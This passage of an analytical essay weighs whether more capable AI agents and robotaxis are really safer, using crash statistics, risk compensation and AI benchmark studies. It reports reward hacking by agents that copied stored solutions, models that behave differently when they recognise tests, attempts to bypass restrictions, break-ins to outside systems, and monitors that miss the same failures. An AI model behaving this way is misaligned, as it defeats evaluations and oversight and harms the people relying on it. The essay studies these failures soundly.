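Kenny could not tell whether pilots had used the screens to attempt harder flights, having no record of how much each type flew in poor visibility. More of that flying could have offset a reduction in risk. However, 24 of the 43 fatal accidents in Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with screens happened in daylight and good visibility, which is evidence against bad weather as the main explanation. In the larger Cessnas, fatal accidents linked to disorientation or loss of awareness were almost 40% less common with screens, relative to time in service.

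However, takeoff and landing accidents were more common with screens in all three groups. Pilots mostly look outside at those moments, so harder trips are not an obvious cause. Kenny suggests that pilots may still have been getting used to the screens, or that speed and altitude are harder to read on them than on dials.

The aviation evidence shows that more demanding use can easily hide an improvement in equipment, but it doesn't establish how much of that use the better equipment caused. More demanding use could also hide improvement in AI agents. The Decoder notes that agents are working alone for longer partly because experienced users set them more ambitious tasks. An agent could therefore improve at every kind of task while its overall error rate stayed the same.

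### When a person and an AI check the same thing

Adding a second checker is a simple way to make work safer, but how much it helps depends on whether the first checker keeps looking. Suppose a person inspecting a laboratory misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the person misses 20% of the hazards that the AI misses, so together they miss 6%. Radpour (2026) uses these figures in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to argue that an AI can improve safety even if it is too inaccurate to work alone.

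Now suppose the person starts to rely on the AI, acting on every hazard it reports but looking less carefully for others. If the person misses 70% of what the AI misses, together they miss 70% of 30%, or 21%. That is slightly worse than the 20% the person misses alone. The AI makes the laboratory safer only if the person still finds more than a third of the hazards the AI misses. Radpour also considers the situation most dangerous when people defer uncritically to a mistaken AI.

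If a better AI misses only 10% of hazards, the person and the AI together miss at most 10%, even if the person finds nothing more. Once an AI misses fewer hazards than the person would alone, relying on it can lose the benefit of a second check. But it can't make the pair less safe than the person was alone, unless the AI's remaining misses are more serious than the person's were or managers respond to the better results by allowing more dangerous work.

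People and AI can work well together in practice. Radpour cites research in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. But people and AI can make the same errors even when the people don't rely on the AI. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automatic check separately screened the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The commands that the check missed apparently also looked harmless to people. Requiring both to approve each command would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, the share would have fallen to 9.5%.

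### What makes the offset small or large

People can respond only to a change that they notice. Drivers can see a wider lane and feel better brakes, and an agent's users see it succeed hundreds of times. But drivers don't notice a stronger car body until they crash. People are therefore less likely to use up the safety gained from improvements that work in the background, although advertising the added safety could undo some of this advantage.

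People also need a reason to change their behavior. The offset is likely to be largest where they benefit from taking less care, as in racing or taxi driving, and where an employer can use a safer machine to speed up the work, as in Amazon's warehouses. Programmers who stop reading permission requests save time on every task, while the rare disaster may harm a customer or a colleague instead.

Rules and design can limit how far behaviour changes. A fixed speed limit, if the police enforce it, prevents drivers from responding to better brakes by driving faster. Passengers can stop watching the road, or even fall asleep, without making a driverless taxi more dangerous, though its owner can still send it onto faster roads.

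The net effect on safety also depends on how much protection people were providing before the change. When pilots and plant operators who catch nearly every fault stop paying attention, safety falls a lot. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about one dangerous command in seven. If real users do no better, no longer requiring their approval reduces safety only slightly, and a mediocre automatic check would be an improvement.

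## Which AI errors shrink as models improve?

New AI models usually make fewer errors overall, but some kinds of error have barely changed, and a few have become more common. How safely people can reduce their checks on a model depends on which errors it still makes. The old checks will still catch most errors if a better model just makes fewer of the same kinds, but they may miss errors of a different kind.

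### Random errors and consistent ones

A model that gets a question wrong ten times may give the same wrong answer each time or several different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured which of these patterns remains as models improve. They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the error *incoherence*. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while 1 means its errors show no consistent direction.

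If a question has four options and A is correct, each reply can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct reply, (1, 0, 0, 0), so it is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. If a model picks A four times in ten and B six times, its average reply is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and its average error is 1.2. The squared bias is the error of that average reply, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

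| Ten replies | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the best and also the most incoherent. On a single question, incoherence rises almost automatically as a model goes from always wrong to usually right, so a high figure is not necessarily bad. The researchers mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but the simpler version used here gave similar patterns.

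The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025 and now well behind the best. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would act in situations such as being disconnected. Each model generally did each task at least 30 times. They also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

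The clearest result was that, in every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared replies to the same question. The longer half of the replies were more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the small imitation models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

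Averaging independent answers reduces random error but not bias. With ten answers, the variance falls to a tenth. This works for exam questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a database, which an agent can't repeat and average.

### Industrial accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues compare failures from variance to industrial accidents. For example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They compare failures from bias to pursuing a wrong goal, because the model keeps producing the same unwanted outcome. Since longer tasks produced more variance, they expect future failures to look more like accidents, except when developers specify goals badly in training, because a better model may pursue those goals more effectively.

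RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence in this technical sense reveals little about danger. A model with almost no error could be highly incoherent by this measure and still be extremely effective at whatever it was doing. RobertM also argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments, and that none of the experiments justifies forecasts about far more capable systems.

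Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the study is about what kind of failures remain, not how many. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would show up as bias. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of advanced systems better than thought experiments do. But in the comments on RobertM's post, the team accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of its safety claims went too far, and it revised its own blog post.

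*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the answers in longer replies would vary more because of the questions, whichever model wrote them. Errors in an agent's long jobs are hard to predict either way, but if this explanation is right, the finding is weaker evidence about how future models will fail.

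The comparison with accidents also doesn't fit every known failure. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of Anthropic's simulations of its earlier incident. If we score these results like the multiple-choice example, with two possible outcomes, bias accounts for 80% of the error. Every copy of a model can share such a failure, as cars in a driverless fleet do.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

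Some safety problems might go away as models improve, without any special effort. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to find out which. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into one ability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no relationship.

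Among the models of that time, the correlation with ability was 82% for a test of moral knowledge and 81% for a test of avoiding common misconceptions. But it was −67% for avoiding sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and between −28% and −43% for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. More able models scored higher on moral knowledge but did not reliably behave better. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

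A match between capability and safety rankings doesn't show how much safer the more capable models are. It also can't show that capability made them safer, since developers may give their strongest models more safety training.

Newer studies mostly find weaker links between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the more capable ones did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44%. That correlation shrank to −16% when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models. The correlation between two other safety tests went from −64% with seven models to about zero with 18, which is a good reason to distrust correlations based on a handful of models. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether agents would choose harmful tools and found a correlation of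 only about 10% between general ability and safe behaviour.

A company's larger or more capable models are less safe in some tests and safer in others. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in everyday situations, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that larger models were safer in all five series it compared on Japanese medical conversations.

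The effect of model size on sycophancy can change from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in the next generation the larger model was slightly less sycophantic. Related errors can also move in opposite directions as models in the same family get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison of two Qwen models that read images. The larger one relied on the wording instead of the picture much less often than the smaller one (4.7% against 27.5%), but had a higher rate of visual sycophancy (95.3% against 72.4%).

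### Robot plans that work but are dangerous

As with AI agents, a model that plans for a robot can become more dangerous because more of its unsafe plans work. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A model can complete this task by leaving the knife on the table, but the safe way is to put it in a closed drawer. The researchers did not tell the models which actions were dangerous.

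Among 18 open models, the share of plans that worked ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size. The share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of tasks completed safely was roughly the product of the two:

safe and working = working × avoids danger

Between the smallest and largest Llama models tested, the share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the rate of avoiding danger rose only from 41% to 52%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of safe, working plans, which rose from about 0.2% to 27%. Dangerous plans that a robot could carry out also rose, from about 0.3% to 25%, mainly because the smallest model's plans almost never worked and about half of the largest model's did.

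GPT-5 and two Gemini models were exceptions to this pattern, avoiding danger in 71% to 81% of their plans. This is probably because of how their developers trained them, although the researchers could not identify the cause. Even so, nearly one in five of GPT-5's working plans was dangerous.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by going in circles and hitting the same targets, because that earned more points than finishing the race. A more capable model can find more of these loopholes, so this error might get worse as models improve.

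By 2025 the same problem had appeared in AI agents. METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on one set of research tasks but 0.7% on another, possibly because the agent could see the scoring program in the first set. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites those figures and reports newer ones from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. The researchers used AI judges to examine 3,810 successful runs, and counted a run as hacking only if there was evidence that the agent had cheated knowingly.

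The largest changes came in SWEBench Pro, in which agents modify real software. In some tasks the project's stored history still contained the official solution, and agents looked it up and copied it. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which an agent cheated at least once.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
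| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits the idea that greater ability makes reward hacking worse, but the later fall shows that it doesn't have to. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%, so the improvement was not merely due to Fable 5.1 failing the tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. However, the test set-ups differed in whether agents could reach the stored history or the internet. An agent that can't reach the answer gets the same 0% as one that can but doesn't, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

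*SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in stronger models, though none was free of it. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier rise, because it is based on a different measure, the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden ones. A weak agent can have a large gap without cheating, by writing code that works only for the visible examples. Stronger agents write more general code, so their gap shrinks even if they are just as likely to copy an answer.

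Training seems to affect reward hacking at least as much as ability does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5% of its tasks, but an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with its sibling model DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's extra training, which rewarded it for success, plausibly caused the difference, but this is one pair of models on one test. A good score also may not carry over to other tasks, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

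### Functional errors and security flaws in code

A programmer soon notices code that doesn't work, but insecure code can work until someone attacks it. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two problems shrink at the same pace. They had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 short programs in five languages, without reminding them about security. They ran each program twice, once to see whether it worked and once with an input designed to exploit a likely flaw.

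In every family, the newest models more often wrote code that was both working and secure, but programs that didn't work and programs that worked but were insecure did not always decline together. For Google's top models, the share of programs that did not work fell from 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share that worked but were insecure fell only from about 31% to 28%, which could be chance. If people used the newer model to write 10% more programs, the number of working but insecure ones would return to about its earlier level.

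OpenAI did better: the share of working but insecure programs fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5, then rose to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found no consistent advantage for companies that keep their models private over those that publish them.

The averages hide large differences between flaws. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote users' text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Switching to another company's model would not avoid that mistake. Other flaws returned after earlier models had mostly avoided them. The newest top models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were more likely than older ones to write search functions that an attacker could use to overload a computer, because they allowed complex search patterns where older models had used plain text search.

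Better tools can remove some flaws whichever model writes the code. Among working programs that check digital signatures, 73% of those written in Go were insecure, compared with only 4% of those in Python, where the usual library makes the programmer specify which signature method is allowed.

Other tests confirm that insecure code is still common, though their rates aren't comparable because the tasks and methods differ. *Broken by Default* (2026) found flaws in 48% to 62% of the programs that seven models wrote for prompts likely to expose them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a test in which attacks succeeded against about half of the correctly working web applications. It also cites a study of coding agents in which most working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the flaw.

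### Error types by trend

The table sorts errors by how their rates have changed as models improved.

| Trend | Type of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Common misconceptions | 81% correlation between avoiding them and ability in 2024 (Ren and colleagues) |
| Shrinking | Code that doesn't work | Down from 31% to 6% for Google's top models (Santos de Moura and colleagues) |
| Shrinking | Robot plans that don't work | Working plans range from 0.4% to 99.3%, rising steeply with size (Zhang and colleagues) |
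| Shrinking unevenly | Working but insecure code | More than halved at OpenAI, little changed at Google (Santos de Moura and colleagues) |
| Steady | Overlooked dangers in robot plans | Avoidance only 38% to 57% across open models, though three private models do better (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Steady | Forgeable log entries | Near the maximum in almost every model (Santos de Moura and colleagues) |
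| Growing | Code that attackers can overload | Worse in the newest top models of three companies (Santos de Moura and colleagues) |
| Unknown | Reward hacking | Rose sharply, then fell in the latest models tested, under unequal conditions (Luo and colleagues) |
| Unknown | Sycophancy | Worse in the larger Gemini 2.5 model, slightly better in the larger Gemini 3.0 (*The Granularity Gap*) |
| Unknown | Blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Link with ability weakened as the researchers added models (Wang and colleagues) |
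| Unknown | Random errors as a share of all errors | Higher on longer tasks, but mixed results for model size (Hägele and colleagues) |

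## How much evidence shows that a system is safer?

To show that one system causes less harm than another, evaluators need to record enough harmful incidents to measure and then compare the systems under similar conditions. Minor crashes are so common that a large driverless fleet can record enough of them within months. Deaths are much rarer, and even the largest fleet has barely driven far enough to support any conclusion about them.

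### Common harms and rare ones

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1. If fatal crashes are random and independent, the chance of having none is:

chance of none = e^(−expected number) = e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

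Ordinary human drivers would therefore have had the same clean record a third of the time. For a clean record to be only 5% likely, the expected number would have to be 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 1.1 gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.7 times the human rate. The record is consistent both with cars that prevent nearly all deaths and with cars that kill twice as many people as human drivers do.

By the same calculation, more common harms take less driving to test. The last column of the table shows how far a fleet would have to drive without a crash of each type to give 95% confidence that its rate was below the human rate.

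| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 50 million miles | Waymo's total | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 4.06 | 203 | 64 | 0.7 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 1.49 | 74 | 14 | 2 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 1.1 | 0 | 136 million |

A gap as large as 14 against 74 would occur by chance far less than once in a trillion tries. If the injury comparison is wrong, the error must be in how the researchers matched the data.

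When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo shows this by keeping its own record fixed and varying the human mileage. Above about 100 million human miles, the margin of error hardly changes. This weakens the objection in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that the comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is marginal beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

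### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety with 95% confidence. The calculation used the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
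| A rate similar to the human one, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| That cars 20% safer than human drivers really are safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileages in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, there would be only a 50% chance of detecting fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo would need more than 50 years at its present 50 million miles a quarter.

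Much safer cars need far fewer miles to demonstrate that they are safer, because a large difference can be detected from only a few deaths. An exact version of RAND's last test, using the same death rate, requires about 1.8 billion miles for cars that are 50% safer and 580 million for cars that are 80% safer. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by as much as they reduce injuries, they could pass that test around the end of 2027.

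Waymo's 271 million miles almost match the 275 million in RAND's first row, but they include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that this was the only death in Waymo's federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. Waymo counts about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so probably between one and three were fatal.

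At the IIHS's human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal-crash involvements. That is more than the four deaths expected at the national rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts as two involvements.

| Waymo's fatal crashes | Estimated rate, as a share of the human rate | 95% upper limit | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 79% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 105% | 6% |
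| 3 | 50% | 130% | 15% |

Waymo's cars are therefore probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but a difference of one or two crashes could change whether the evidence passes the usual 95% test. The calculation also assumes that the IIHS's areas are comparable to Waymo's newer territory. Waymo still considers its mileage too small to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

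A fall in injury crashes may not bring an equal fall in fatal crashes, because the ratio between them can change. In the IIHS data, human drivers had one fatal crash for every 68 non-fatal injury crashes. If that ratio held for Waymo, an 81% fall in injury crashes would mean an 81% fall in fatal ones. But by Waymo's own figures, about one in 18 human injury crashes causes serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. This difference favours Waymo, but moving a fleet onto freeways could raise the share of injury crashes that are serious or fatal.

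Researchers can also study deaths through simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. But the study can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause, because it started from crashes that people had caused.

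### Safer than whom?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same places because it wants to know how the cars change the status quo. That comparison suits a city deciding whether to allow them. A passenger may care more about how the cars compare with, for example, professional taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public source reports taxi drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail.

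Waymo's advantage over the average car is far too large to be explained by automatic emergency braking. Some critics quoted by Infobae say the comparison mainly proves that such braking works, since the average car may be old. Waymo estimates that the braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of the total, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. The Swiss Re insurance figures imply fairly similar reductions for people in the newest cars, who had 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Differences of this size could still account for a small safety advantage.

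A sober, attentive driver is a harder benchmark to beat than the average driver, and that driver's crash rate is also harder to measure. Crash records may show which drivers had been drinking, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or distracted. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If none of those crashes would have happened without these factors, and drunk, distracted or tired drivers covered few of the total miles, careful drivers would have about half the average fatal crash rate. A car with a rate 40% below average would then be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

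The table applies these adjustments to injury crashes. The hypothetical car has 3.3 per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.67.

| Baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Hypothetical car | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | 12% lower | 82% lower |
| Driver of a newer car | 3.0 | 10% higher | 78% lower |
| Sober, attentive driver (rough guess) | 1.9 | 74% higher | 65% lower |
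| No journey | 0 | 3.3 added | 0.67 added |

The guess for the careful driver is probably too strict, since alcohol plays a smaller part in minor crashes than in fatal ones. Waymo's cars do better than every kind of driver, so its supporters and critics have little reason to argue about which driver to compare them with. For a company whose cars are only slightly better than the average driver, that choice would determine whether the cars counted as safer.

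A robotaxi ride's effect on safety depends on what it replaces. If someone takes one instead of driving home drunk, the ride reduces risk by much more than the average. If the same person would have stayed at home, it adds a small risk. The fleet's effect on total crashes therefore depends on how many of its miles replace human driving, not on total traffic. Waymo instead uses total traffic, arguing that it would have to grow by over 80% before the company's cars caused more crashes overall.

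The human baseline also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car 20% safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been 27% more dangerous than those of 2013. The baseline can also get worse, as Koopman and Widen's later figure of one death per 74 million miles is about 1.35 per 100 million.

### Matching the crashes and the miles

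After choosing a baseline, researchers must make sure that both sides of the comparison measure the same thing. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations for doing this. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, which means judging cars by their past record on the road. Staff from Waymo, Cruise, the IIHS, insurers and universities helped write the checklist.

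The checklist first recommends matching both the crashes and the exposure, such as miles driven. Removing human freeway crashes but keeping freeway miles, for example, would make people look safer than they are. Some differences are hard to remove. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, but Waymo can't match the hours its cars drive because its source for human mileage gives only yearly averages. When a bias remains, the checklist recommends testing how much it matters or choosing the assumption that makes the automated car look worse.

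The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because miles per crash can mislead. Suppose one driverless car averages 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, and another averages 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than human drivers do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

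Other recommendations ask researchers to describe the cars and roads they studied, publish the uncertainty, and be careful about inferring severe crashes from minor ones. Following the checklist doesn't make a study independent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company running a system often has both the best data on it and an interest in the result. The IIHS counted crashes its own way, but it still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

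### Tesla's robotaxi record

Without mileage, outsiders can't do even that much. Tesla's early robotaxi service in Austin shows how little can be concluded from a single total. Boshouwers reports in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Tesla's cars had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles between June and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. The headline's "4 times" comes from comparing that rate with the news site Electrek's estimate for human drivers of one crash every 200,000 miles, which allows for unreported crashes.

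That human figure is probably too low. It started from one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which is close to the national rate for crashes. The rate for crashed vehicles, which is the right comparison for a fleet, is almost 1.8 times as high. If Electrek did use the rate for crashes, correcting it would leave Tesla's cars at about twice the human rate.

The IIHS's method gives an even wider range. At the rate the IIHS found for human drivers in Austin, 500,000 miles would produce 1.7 police-reported crashes. If all nine Tesla crashes were serious enough for a police report, Tesla's rate was about five times as high. If only 22% were serious enough, the share the IIHS estimated for driverless cars in earlier years, Tesla had two such crashes and roughly matched human drivers. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the federal reporting rules no longer covered many minor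 crashes by then.

A comparison with Waymo is more informative. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 federally reported crashes per million miles up to 2024, when companies had to report almost any contact. Tesla's cars had 18 per million, even though the reporting rules were narrower and safety monitors aboard could prevent some crashes. At Waymo's rate, the chance of nine or more crashes in 500,000 miles would be only about 1%. Differences between the cities could explain some of the gap, but the evidence suggests that Tesla's cars did worse in those first months.

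Boshouwers sees possible progress because only two of the nine crashes happened in the last two months. But at a steady rate there would have been about three, and Tesla gave no monthly mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and whether anyone was supervising, which would answer most of these questions.

### When the system or its surroundings change

Driverless cars change while researchers are still collecting data on them. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. About 18% of those miles came from the latest quarter, so a serious fault in the newest version could have little effect on the overall crash rate for some time.

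Changes in the rate of common harms take less time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a crash rate has doubled, a company needs to collect data for roughly as long as it would take to have nine crashes at the old rate. At Waymo's present mileage, that is about three and a half weeks for injury crashes and about four years for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, by which time the company will have replaced the software many times.

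New cities raise the same problem. Waymo (2026) first analysed Atlanta in June, after 5.4 million driverless miles there. Human drivers would have had about 36 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo had about five, which is convincing evidence that it had a lower injury crash rate. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, and Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about 29% of the time.

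Evidence from other cities should inform judgements about Waymo's safety in Atlanta. In all five areas it analysed up to March 2026, Waymo had between 62% and 90% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, close to the 64% and 55% found in earlier studies they list. If the advantage had depended on one software version or one set of streets, it would probably not have lasted as both changed.

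A system with a good safety record can still fail in new conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has significant snow, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about driving in it. The record on city streets also didn't show how often the cars would enter closed freeway lanes. An evaluator can reasonably carry over evidence about abilities that both settings require, such as noticing a pedestrian, but has to test the new demands separately. Results carry over even less well between companies, whose driverless systems may be entirely different.

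### Counting incidents with AI agents

AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure like the mile, which crash researchers all accept even though they disagree about which miles to count. Evaluators can count an agent's incidents per response, task, session or hour, and the choice affects how safe the agent appears. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, for example, fewer than 0.01% of responses contained an attempt to bypass restrictions. If attempts were independent, a session of 500 responses would have up to a 5% chance of containing at least one.

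The unit used to measure incident rates matters most when agents improve, because people then give them longer tasks. Suppose an old agent causes one incident in 1,000 one-hour tasks, and a new one causes one incident in 100 ten-hour tasks. The new agent's incident rate is ten times as high per task but the same per hour. Neither rate measures how much damage the incidents did.

Even the number of incidents can be unclear. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, since about 700 agents took part. The total also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. Anthropic found three of its break-ins only when it searched old records, so a company with poor monitoring could report fewer incidents than a careful competitor.

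Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone making such a comparison first state the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, what the system is compared with and how the data were produced. For agents, the hardest part is often finding a human baseline. Police records show how often people crash, but there is no similar public record of how many times programmers delete the wrong database per thousand hours of work.

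Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving the old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions. Agents can also build up experience much faster than cars. Three million tasks without a destructive action would give 95% confidence that the rate of such actions was below one in a million tasks, but only if the tasks resemble real work and failures are independent. A common-cause failure might not occur in any of those three million tasks, yet could later damage thousands of systems within hours.

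### Tests that a model may recognise

A car's brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and behaves safely in those, but does something harmful in 5% of the rest. The measured rate of harmful behaviour will be 2%, but the rate in real use will be 5% if the model never mistakes real use for a test.

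Tests can also overstate the danger. The newer Claude models that acted harmfully in Anthropic's simulations had recognised them as simulations, and might behave better when they recognise that real people could get hurt. But such a model could still do harm if it treated a real situation as a test, as Mythos 5 did.

More tests of the same kind won't remove this bias, because repetition reduces only random error. Developers can make the tests more realistic, as Anthropic did when it edited records to make the real setting clearer, and check whether the behaviour changes. They can also monitor real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, but they will see only the situations that arise and the misbehaviour their monitors catch.

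### Disasters with no past frequency

A clean record gives almost no reassurance about a disaster that has never happened. If people used AI agents widely for three years without a catastrophe, the calculation used for Waymo's zero deaths would put the 95% upper limit at one catastrophe a year. Even that limit assumes that the agents and their uses stayed the same throughout.

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes and can reveal a weakness early. Anthropic learned more from the six runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems than from the thousands of uneventful ones. But nobody knows how many such break-ins to expect for each catastrophe, and the ratio could change with the next model, just as the ratio of deaths to injuries can change when cars move to faster roads.

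An evaluator can also divide a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, as Anthropic does when it separates the chance of a harmful attempt from the chance that the attempt succeeds. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors multiply. If each of four estimates could be three times too low, the final figure could be 81 times too low.

The steps may also depend on one another. If a model gets past each of two monitors one time in 100, multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance that it gets past both. But the true figure could be close to one in 100 if both monitors tend to miss the same things.

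## Finding the hazards that a more capable system adds

An estimate of total harm can include only the hazards someone has listed. Old hazards are easy to list because they have already hurt people. A hazard that comes with a new ability may not have hurt anyone yet, and if analysts overlook it, the upgrade will look safer than it is.

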